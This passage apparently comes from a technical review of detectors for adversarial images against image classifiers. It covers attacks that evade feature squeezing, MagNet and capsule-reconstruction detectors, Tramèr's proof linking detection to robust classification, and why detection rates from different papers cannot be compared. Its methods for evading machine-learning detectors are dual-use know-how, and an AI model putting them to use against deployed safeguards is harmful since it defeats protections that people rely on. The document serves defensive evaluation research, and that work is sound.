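In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) tested the later version with its original thresholds. They made standard attacks stronger rather than designing one around the detector. One of these, the elastic-net attack (EAD), adds a penalty on the L1 distance (the sum of all pixel changes) to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The penalty removes small changes and concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 100 images from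 each set. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and escapes the detector.

| Data | Confidence | Carlini-Wagner, success | Carlini-Wagner, L2 size | EAD, success | EAD, L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
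| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

Xu and colleagues used a confidence of 10. Raising the confidence makes the wrong label remain after squeezing. Stronger PGD had the same effect in tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues.

EAD did slightly worse than Carlini-Wagner at a confidence of 50 on CIFAR-10, although Sharma and Chen state that it did better in all cases. They also describe the visual distortion as minimal, based on sample pictures, but iterated FGSM reached 100% success on MNIST only with changes of 0.9 per pixel, which visibly damage the digits. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes of 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels.

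### MagNet

Meng and Chen claimed security against an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in place, but only if the attacker does not know the parameters of MagNet's autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner attacked it under those conditions. They trained their own autoencoders and searched for images that got past all of them, expecting the same images to get past MagNet's.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, tested on the first 1,000 test images of each set with a random target class, succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 change rose from 1.64 without a defence to 2.25 with MagNet on MNIST (37%), and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%). Both increases are larger than the roughly 30% given in their paper's conclusion. A change of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 is only about two brightness levels per pixel value. The published code did not include MagNet's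 CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner built it from the description in the MagNet paper.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a later attack that needed no knowledge of MagNet. They generated adversarial images with EAD against the unprotected classifier, then passed them to the protected one. They tested 1,000 correctly classified images from each set. They also tried to strengthen MagNet with larger autoencoders, using 256 filters per layer instead of three. On MNIST they added the divergence detectors that MagNet normally uses only on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best success rate over all the settings tried.

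| Attack and version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, standard MagNet | 10% | 52% |
| EAD, standard MagNet | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| EAD, larger autoencoders | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| EAD, added divergence detectors | 55.6% | already included |
| EAD, larger autoencoders and added detectors | 66.3% | not applicable |

The larger autoencoders improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner but weakened it against EAD. A more capable autoencoder may copy EAD's concentrated changes more faithfully, which would lower the reconstruction error and leave the perturbation in the cleaned image. The divergence detectors helped more but reduced accuracy on normal MNIST images from 99.1% to 97.8%.

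Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published results, even with the original training settings. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against their copy on 52% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas Meng and Chen had reported that MagNet stopped more than 80% at every confidence level. A weak copy may explain part of EAD's success on CIFAR-10. It can't explain the gap between 10% and 90% on MNIST, because Carlini-Wagner and EAD were tested against the same copy.

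The size of EAD's changes is less clear. In seven of the eight EAD settings on MNIST, Lu and colleagues report an L1 size smaller than the L2 size, which is impossible if both describe the same changes in the same units. If the L2 figures are correct, EAD made larger changes than Carlini-Wagner (2.80 against 1.48), which may explain some of its advantage.

Several of the same researchers then tried to repair MagNet. *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) added a detector that estimates how much information the classifier's prediction on an image shares with its prediction on the rebuilt copy. With this detector, MagNet stopped 41.8% of EAD images on MNIST at a confidence of 15, up from 9.7%. On CIFAR-10, the gain against EAD was at most 3 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues tested only attackers unaware of the defence.

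### Rebuilding the image from its predicted class

An attacker who changes a classifier's prediction may also change what the autoencoder rebuilds. Qin, Frosst and colleagues use this effect for detection in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Their capsule network has a group of numbers for each class that encodes whether the class is present and how it looks, such as how a digit slants. The decoder receives only the numbers for the predicted class. If an attacker makes the network label a 1 as a 7, the decoder draws a 7, and the mismatch with the input image raises the reconstruction error.

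Qin and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of normal validation images, then attacked their own detector with full access to the model. The attack alternates between steps that change the prediction and steps that lower the reconstruction error. It can change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The table gives the undetected rate, the share of all attempts that reach the target class and escape detection. The ordinary network rebuilds the image from its full code, without selecting a class.

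| Data | Capsule network, standard PGD | Capsule network, attack on the detector | Ordinary network, standard PGD | Ordinary network, attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 33.7% | 0% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 29.8% | 19% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | 46% | 79.2% | 86% | 99.3% |

The detector made the attack harder on MNIST. Standard PGD reached the target class in 86% of attempts on the capsule network, but the attack that also targeted the detector did so in only 50.7%. About two thirds of those successes escaped detection. An ordinary network that also rebuilt the image from the predicted class alone had an undetected rate of 68.1% on MNIST, only slightly lower than the 71.2% without class selection. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the capsule design.

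Evading the detector also often changes the image visibly. Many of the undetected images made against the capsule network look like the target class, so a house number altered to be classified as 0 resembles a 0. Qin and colleagues argue that such images are no longer adversarial and that a detector is right to accept them. This fits the definition of an adversarial example as an altered image that a person would still give its original label. But they show only sample images and don't measure how many people would change their answer, and they acknowledge that some of the images are adversarial in the usual sense.

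The attack's success on Fashion-MNIST also depended on how similar the classes were. The attacker could often turn a shirt into a pullover or a coat, but could turn an ankle boot only into a sandal or a sneaker.

Qin and colleagues expect their method to have difficulty with more complex images. Two photographs of the same kind of object can be far apart in L2 distance, and a code for one class can't be expected to rebuild everything in the background. They did not test the method on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

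### Secrecy, visible damage and cost

Defenders can reply that a real attacker won't know the detector's exact parameters. Meng and Chen suggested training several autoencoders and choosing one at random. This helps only if the autoencoders disagree about the altered image. If an image fools eight out of sixteen, random choice stops it half the time, but if it fools all sixteen, the choice makes no difference. The attack on MagNet produced images that fooled many autoencoders at once, and nearly all of these images also fooled autoencoders the attacker had never seen.

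Choosing between different designs may offer more protection. *Adversarial Example Defenses* tested three other detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that 18% to 96% of images built to evade one also evaded another, depending on the pair. An attacker who knows all three can still target them together. This needed an average L2 change of only 0.18, compared with 0.11 without a defence.

A defence could also be useful if it forced attackers to make changes that people can see. The early feature squeezing detector roughly tripled the L2 change needed on both data sets, while MagNet increased it by half or less. The change needed without a defence on CIFAR-10 is so small that tripling it still leaves a change of a few brightness levels. Visible changes also help only if somebody looks at the images, and an automatic classifier usually runs without anyone doing so.

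The effort an attack requires is a weaker protection. Training copies of MagNet takes some work, but its autoencoders are small, with three layers in the CIFAR-10 version. The strengthened attacks on feature squeezing and the EAD attack on MagNet required no copy of the defence.

### Memory modules and hidden gradients

Gong, Adhikarla, Shibly and their colleagues did not test their memory modules as detectors against an adaptive attacker. The closest thing to such a test came from Carlini, Rando and colleagues, whose language-model agents attacked Memory Defense and mostly failed. Memory Defense only cleans images, so the agents had no detection score to evade. They also often failed to compute usable gradients, which alone can make a defence look strong.

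Gradients can disappear when a step in the defence changes its output in jumps. For example, if colour reduction turns each pixel black or white, values of 0.30 and 0.31 both become black. The gradient there is zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. Raising the pixel to 0.51 would turn it white, but the attack cannot find this change from the gradient.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked 1-bit colour reduction on MNIST in two ways. One left the rounding out of the gradient calculation and checked its effect afterwards, and the other searched over rounded images directly. Both succeeded on every image, but the first needed an average L2 change of only 3.86, compared with 7.49 for the second. Testing with the second attack alone would have made the defence look almost twice as strong as it was.

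Memory Defense makes a similar abrupt choice when it selects the stored vectors of a single class. A slight change to the image usually leaves the selected class the same, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find out how to change the class. This could explain why Memory Defense's accuracy hardly varied with the strength of the attack. MemAE obscures the gradient less, because the continuous formula that Gong and colleagues use to remove small weights would also give an attacker a usable gradient.

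A convincing test of a memory-based detector would include attacks that need no gradients, such as the search over rotations that Engstrom and colleagues used. It should also show that the defence fails when the attacker is allowed to make very large changes. If the defence still works, the attack is probably flawed.

### What a robust detector would imply

Many researchers have assumed that detecting an adversarial example is easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it can be. A detector that is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that labels every input and is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$.

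Here, a "robust" system must accept the normal image $x$ and label it correctly, and it must also reject or correctly label every altered image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have moved by up to $\varepsilon/2$. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
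2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

The search must find something, because the original image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x')\ \le\ d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

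The detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so any image it accepts in that range has the correct label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

The classifier is impractical because step 2 searches a vast space of images, which is intractable for a deep network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. If a detector's results imply a far better classifier than anyone has built, they therefore deserve as much scepticism as a claim to have built that classifier.

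He applied this check to 14 published detectors. When a paper gave separate error rates, he added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the total error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% for L2 changes of up to 4, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This implies that a classifier could reach at least 56% accuracy under changes of up to 2, but the best known classifier reached only 10%.

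The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best available, mostly because results against fixed attacks were treated as if they covered every attack. For feature squeezing, one of the twelve, the ImageNet results imply an accuracy of at least 67% under L2 changes of up to 0.5, while the best classifier in the comparison reached 54%.

On CIFAR-10, MagNet handled 86.8% of normal images correctly and stopped every FGSM image with changes of 0.050. If no attack of that size could do better than FGSM, the same arithmetic would imply a classifier with 86.8% accuracy under changes of half that size, 0.025, or about 6 brightness levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 79% accurate at 4 levels and 59% at 10. MagNet's perfect FGSM score is therefore much more likely to reflect a weak attack than a robust defence, and later attacks on MagNet confirmed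 this.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, though the detector is computationally inefficient. Defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy closely match this relationship. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and one such detector has 37% for changes of up to 8 levels.

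The theorem leaves room for robust detection, because it allows a detector to cover twice the distance that a classifier can. A strong detection claim would also be less surprising if someone found a way to make classifiers more robust with heavy computation. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not obey it. It is also an open question whether randomness at test time can improve robustness. The result concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector may still catch most attacks from people who don't know it is there.

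### Attacks on reconstruction error in other tasks

In 2026, researchers attacked detectors that use reconstruction error for a different task, recognising AI-generated images. These detectors pass an image through the autoencoder of an image generator. The autoencoder usually reconstructs a generated image with less error than a real photograph, so a low error marks the image as generated. The attacker therefore tries to raise the error, whereas an attacker facing MagNet has to keep it low.

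Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested three such detectors on 300 generated and 100 real images. Changes of 3 or 4 brightness levels generally lowered the AUC to 0.5 or less, no better than guessing. Images made to attack one generator's autoencoder also worked against detectors that used a different one, so keeping the choice of autoencoder secret would offer little protection here either.

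The attack remained effective after the images were compressed or blurred, although very light compression helped the detectors slightly. Demchenko and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but acknowledge that the more effective of their two attacks is more noticeable.

This attacker has an easier task than one facing an adversarial-example detector, because there is no separate classifier to fool and a small disturbance is more likely to worsen a reconstruction than to improve it. The result shows that small changes can control reconstruction error, but it does not show that they can lower the error while also causing a chosen misclassification. The direct evidence that they can do both comes from the attacks on MagNet and the capsule network.

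Other recent work still doesn't test detectors against adaptive attackers. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) study network traffic that an existing attack framework converts into grey-scale images. The framework's attack alters only the timing of packets, and both of Bunzel and Siwakoti's detectors look for disturbances in the timing data. One caught 99.7% of the attacks and the other 98.6%, with almost no false alarms. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, and they warn that someone who altered other parts of the traffic could evade the detectors. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

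## Why detection rates from different papers cannot be set side by side

The table lists five published rates for feature squeezing, which range from 20.8% to 98.2%.

| Rate | Source | Data | Attack | Measure | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | Xu and colleagues | MNIST | Ten attacks together | Successful attacks flagged | 4.0% |
| 84.5% | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Eleven attacks together | Successful attacks flagged | 4.9% |
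| 20.8% | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | Successful attacks flagged | 4.9% |
| Over 78% | Deng and colleagues | Road images, three steering models | Five attacks | Adversarial images flagged, apparently including failed attacks | 5% |
| 35.7% | Shibly and colleagues | Road images, DAVE-2 | FGSM, black-box | "Defence success" | Not stated |

The 84.5% and 20.8% detection rates come from the same detector, threshold and classifier, and only the attacks differ. Most other pairs of rows differ in several ways at once. The detector itself also changes for a steering model, which has no class probabilities to compare.

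### Which attacks go into the denominator

In *Towards Autonomous Driving Model Resistant to Adversarial Attack*, Shibly and colleagues calculate attack success as a share of all adversarial examples. Without a defence, FGSM hijacked the steering model in 33.2% of cases and AdvGAN in 97.2%. They report defence success rates of 93.8% against FGSM and 91.2% against AdvGAN, which makes FGSM look slightly easier to stop.

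Suppose that the defence success rates also cover all attacked frames, and that the defence never turns a failed attack into a successful one. For every 1,000 frames, the results would then be:

| | FGSM | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed without a defence | 332 | 972 |
| Attacks that succeed despite the defence | 62 | 88 |
| Attacks that the defence stops | 270 | 884 |
| Share of otherwise successful attacks stopped | 81% | 91% |

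The order is reversed, and the defence now handles AdvGAN better than FGSM. Counted this way, a system that did nothing would score 66.8% against FGSM and 2.8% against AdvGAN. If Shibly and colleagues counted only attacks that would have succeeded, their published rates need no adjustment.

In the black-box test, AdvGAN succeeded 87.7% of the time without a defence, and feature squeezing had a defence success rate of 31.6%. If that rate was also calculated over all frames, feature squeezing stopped only 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

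The choice of denominator matters more when more attacks fail. When Xu and colleagues tightened their threshold to match MagNet's false positive rate, including failed attacks lowered the detection rate on MNIST by almost ten percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every attack had succeeded, including them lowered the rate only from 61.88% to 60.87%.

### Detection mixed with purification

MagNet's defence success rate counts both the adversarial images its detectors catch and those its reformer restores to the correct label, so it does not show the detectors' share. Without the reformer, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the reconstruction-error detectors, which caught 57.3% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen reported 93.4% for the whole system. Both figures could describe the same defence if the reformer restored the correct label on about 85% of the images that the detectors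 missed.

For the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack, the corresponding figures are 13.2% and 83.0%, and the reformer would have to correct about 80% of the rest. The two groups used different classifiers and attack settings, and Aldahdooh and colleagues also left out the divergence detectors, so the calculation shows only that the published rates are compatible.

A single filter can also have very different scores for purification and detection. After 2-by-2 median smoothing, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Xu and colleagues used correctly labelled 38% of 100 FGSM images, 15 of which had not fooled it even before smoothing. A detector built on that filter alone flagged 18.8% of the FGSM images that had fooled the classifier.

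### The same words for different errors

Hussain and Hong's "false detection rate" in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* counts missed attacks that affect the steering, not false alarms.

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 normal frames and 100 adversarial ones. It flags 50 of the normal frames and 93 of the adversarial ones, and four of the seven attacks it misses change the steering enough to matter. The false positive rate is 5%, but 35% of the alarms are false (50 out of 143). The false detection rate, defined as the share of adversarial frames that are missed and change the steering enough to matter, is 4%. It would still be 4% if the detector flagged all 1,000 normal frames, because it counts only adversarial frames.

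### False positives when attacks are rare

Most tests use similar numbers of normal and adversarial images, but a working system may see very few attacks. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}.$$

If 100 of 100,000 camera frames are attacks, a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate will catch 98 of the attacks. It will also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 normal frames, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real attacks.

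A stricter threshold misses more attacks, but it can raise the share of alarms that are real. With the stricter MNIST setting that Xu and colleagues used, the detection rate is 78.75% and the false positive rate is 0.40%. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, about 16% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 98%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent normal images with no false alarms.

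Readers can also use a paper's precision, the share of alarms that are real, to work out a false positive rate that the paper doesn't highlight. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, not the group behind DAFAR) reports precision and recall for a detector called AEAE. AEAE rebuilds the image with a small autoencoder and measures both the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's prediction. It uses an isolation forest to flag images whose pair of numbers is unusual compared with the pairs from normal images. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point that is quickly isolated as an outlier.

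On ImageNet, AEAE detected every adversarial image from the two stronger FGSM settings, with a precision of 78.13%. The test used 50 normal images and their adversarial versions, so that precision implies 14 false alarms (50/64 = 78.13%), or 28% of the normal images. The same calculation for the Carlini-Wagner tests gives 23 false alarms, or 46%. In the weakest of those tests, AEAE caught 60% of the attacks, which is not much better than flagging images at random.

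Liu and colleagues describe AEAE's ImageNet results as a significant improvement over feature squeezing. They quote feature squeezing's detection rates as 43% against FGSM and 64% against iterated FGSM. These match the rates reported by Xu and colleagues, whose detector had a false positive rate of 8.33%. AEAE detected 64% to 66% of iterated FGSM attacks. In the iterated attacks, Xu and colleagues changed pixel values by at most 0.004, while the changes in the AEAE tests reached 0.1 to 0.2.

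### One attack name, many settings

FGSM on CIFAR-10 has meant changes of 0.016 in one study and 0.3 in another. The table compares the settings in three papers.

| Source | FGSM change per pixel value | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.016 | 4 |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 0.031, 0.063 and 0.125 | 8, 16 and 32 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 26, 51 and 77 |

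Doubling the size of an attack's pixel changes can greatly raise the detection rate. In tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet's detectors caught 0.7% of FGSM images at 8 levels, 3.1% at 16 and 100% at 32. MagNet would therefore appear to fail against FGSM in a paper that tested only 16 levels, and to catch every image in one that tested only 32.

An attack can change an image by less than its stated limit. Liu and colleagues ran iterated FGSM with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, but the resulting images had the same average distances from the originals by all three measures, and the largest change was 0.200 both times. The attack probably ran out of steps before it reached the higher limit, so the average over all attacks seems to include the same test twice.

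Averages also depend on which attacks the researchers include. Xu and colleagues reported a detection rate of 84.5% across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. Without FGSM and iterated FGSM, the rate would have been 93.8%. In the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, feature squeezing averaged 43.9% over 18 attack settings on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues list only nine of those settings, which average 26.0%, while the nine they omit average 61.8%.

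An attack's name can change when one paper reports another's results. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested a high-confidence version of Carlini-Wagner, which they label "CW-HCA". Liu and colleagues list the same results as the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, but used confidence settings of only 0 to 1.5 in their own tests of that version, so the two sets of results are for different attacks.

### What the attacker had access to

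"White-box" may describe an attacker who knows only the classifier or one who also knows the detector. The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. Shibly and colleagues include attackers who train a substitute model and attack it. Aldahdooh and colleagues call that a "gray box" attack and reserve "black box" for attackers who rely on the victim model's inputs and outputs.

The difference matters even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues made adversarial images using the CIFAR-10 classifier and a substitute that differed from it by one extra layer. The table shows how many of the successful images were caught by feature squeezing.

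| Attack | Made on the classifier | Made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM, 8 levels | 8.7% | 54.2% |
| PGD, 8 levels | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| PGD, L1 limit of 5 | 75.6% | 41.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 56.2% | 29.6% |
| Average of all settings tested | 43.9% | 44.5% |

The two averages are nearly identical, although the rates for iterated FGSM differ by 45 percentage points. A strong iterated attack can push an image far into the wrong class of the model it was made on. The same image may fool a different model less firmly, and squeezing can then undo the mistake. Weak attacks may show the opposite pattern because only their more robust images still fool another model. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not test either explanation.

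### Copied and rebuilt baselines

A table that lists several detectors may combine results from different experiments. Liu and colleagues compare AEAE with six other detectors on CIFAR-10. All the individual detection and false positive rates for those six match the results of Aldahdooh and colleagues to the last digit, so they appear to be copied.

Liu and colleagues tested AEAE on a DenseNet classifier with 94.84% accuracy, using 100 normal images and their adversarial versions. Aldahdooh and colleagues had used a different network with 89.11% accuracy. AEAE's reported lead may therefore be partly due to the classifier or the choice of images.

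The comparison also contains arithmetic errors. AEAE's nine detection rates average 94.6%, but the table gives 95.57% and the text 95.70%. LID, a detector that learns from adversarial examples, has a printed average of 69.34%, but its nine rates average 76.5%. AEAE still ranks first after correction, but LID moves ahead of another detector, NSS.

Rerunning a baseline can also mislead, because the copy may not match the original. Lu and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce MagNet's published results even with the original training settings. Xu and colleagues configured MagNet's detectors from the published description and caught 50.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1.28%. Aldahdooh and colleagues caught 10.1%, at a false positive rate of 0.77%. The two studies also used different attacks and classifiers, so the gap can't be attributed to the copies alone.

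Even the original researchers may use one name for two versions of a detector. One adaptive attack beat an early version of feature squeezing on every MNIST image. When Xu and colleagues ran the attack against their later version, which had a much lower threshold and protected a different classifier, it succeeded on 68% of images.

### Small samples

Xu and colleagues don't report how many images they tested, but all their detection rates for FGSM on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/48, so the 20.8% must be 10 images out of 48. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 34%. Aldahdooh and colleagues measured 29.3% for FGSM on the same data, and the difference may be due to chance, even before accounting for their stronger attack and different classifier.

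A perfect score is also uncertain when the test set is small. The detector caught all 47 images from one L2 Carlini-Wagner test on CIFAR-10, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 92%.

Across the eleven attacks, 459 of 543 successful adversarial images were detected, which matches the published 84.53%. The false positive rate of 4.93% is consistent with 27 false alarms among 548 normal images, with a confidence interval of 3.4% to 7.1%. On MNIST, the stricter false positive rate of 0.40% comes from only two false alarms, so its interval is 0.1% to 1.4%, and the comparison with MagNet depends on those two images.

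The 543 adversarial images all come from the same 100 photographs, so they carry less information than images made from 543 different photographs would. A photograph that is easy to squeeze correctly may raise the detection rate for several attacks at once. A confidence interval calculated as if the images were independent will usually be too narrow.

### Eight detectors in one test

Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided many of these problems by running eight detectors on the same classifiers and attacks. They also released their code and set up a benchmark website where other researchers can add results.

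Three of the detectors are trained on adversarial examples. KD+BU combines the density of normal data around an image with the classifier's uncertainty, LID uses the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours, and NSS detects unnatural image statistics. The other five are trained only on normal images. Among them, DNR and SFAD train extra classifiers on the protected network's hidden layers and reject images on which those classifiers have low confidence. NIC checks whether each layer's output and the change from one layer to the next are typical of normal images.

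The table gives the average detection rates on CIFAR-10. "Direct" attacks use the classifier's gradients, "substitute" attacks use a similar model's gradients, and "query" attacks do not need gradients. The false positive rates were measured with the direct attacks.

| Detector | Direct | Substitute | Query | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 78.7% | not tested | 58.2% | 10.1% |
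| LID | 67.1% | 30.4% | 88.8% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | 51.7% | 65.5% | 93.0% | 10.9% |
| NSS | 47.9% | 46.8% | 22.8% | 6.6% |
| KD+BU | 46.3% | 26.0% | 33.5% | 3.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 5.1% |
| DNR | 27.2% | 29.3% | 45.5% | 10.0% |
| MagNet, reconstruction error only | 10.1% | 13.8% | 24.5% | 0.8% |

NIC ranks first against direct attacks, and SFAD ranks first against the other two kinds. The ranking also depends on the dataset. Against direct attacks, feature squeezing ranks second on MNIST, with an average of 94.6%, but seventh on SVHN, a dataset of street-number images, with 35.1%.

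The unequal false positive rates make parts of this ranking unreliable. Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for a 5% rate with MagNet on CIFAR-10, but MagNet's detectors flagged only 0.77% of normal test images. A looser threshold would have caught more attacks, but nobody can calculate how many more without the full ROC curve.

Some comparisons are still valid because one detector has both a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate. Against direct attacks on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught more than DNR did, with half the false positive rate. On SVHN, MagNet caught 40.4% of direct attacks at a false positive rate of 0.5%, while feature squeezing caught 35.1% at 5.1%.

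A detection rate is also easier to interpret alongside the same detector's false positive rate. SFAD caught 11.0% of the images from one PGD setting on CIFAR-10 and flagged 10.9% of normal images, so it could not tell them apart. On Tiny ImageNet, NSS caught about 20% of the images from three weak PGD settings, while MagNet caught less than 1%. But NSS also flagged 21.8% of normal images, so its higher detection rate does not show that it was better at recognizing these attacks.

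Aldahdooh and colleagues trained KD+BU and LID separately for each attack, then tested them on other images from that attack. This gave both detectors an advantage that the table doesn't show, since their averages are for a defender who already knows which attack is coming. NIC, by contrast, ran without full tuning because it needs so much computation. Its 100% detection rate against every attack on Tiny ImageNet should be checked independently.

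Two studies can rank detectors differently even if each tests them under a common setup. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues found MagNet well ahead of feature squeezing at the same false positive rate. Aldahdooh and colleagues found feature squeezing ahead, with a detection rate of 94.6% to MagNet's 78.7%, but its false positive rate was 5.3% to MagNet's 0.2%. They also included weak PGD attacks, and MagNet's detectors caught as few as 5% of these. A common setup makes detectors within one experiment easier to compare, but their ranking still depends on the attacks and thresholds the researchers chose.

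### What a comparable result must state

Readers can compare a detection rate with one from another paper only if both papers give the following details:

- the data set, the protected model and its accuracy on normal inputs
- the version and settings of each attack, the size of the changes it made, and its success rate without a defence
- what the attacker knew about the model and, separately, about the detector
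- whether the rate includes failed attacks, and for a steering model, how large an error counts as success
- separate results for detection and purification
- the false positive rate on normal inputs that played no part in setting the threshold, ideally with the full ROC curve
- the number of images behind every rate, and a rate for each attack as well as the average
- for every rival detector, whether the researchers ran the original code, rebuilt the detector or copied the published figures

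The 20.8% in the opening table means that feature squeezing flagged 10 of 48 adversarial CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a DenseNet whose accuracy was 94.84%. The images were made using untargeted FGSM, with changes of 0.016 per pixel value. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 85 of 100 starting images. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, which also flagged 27 of 548 normal images.
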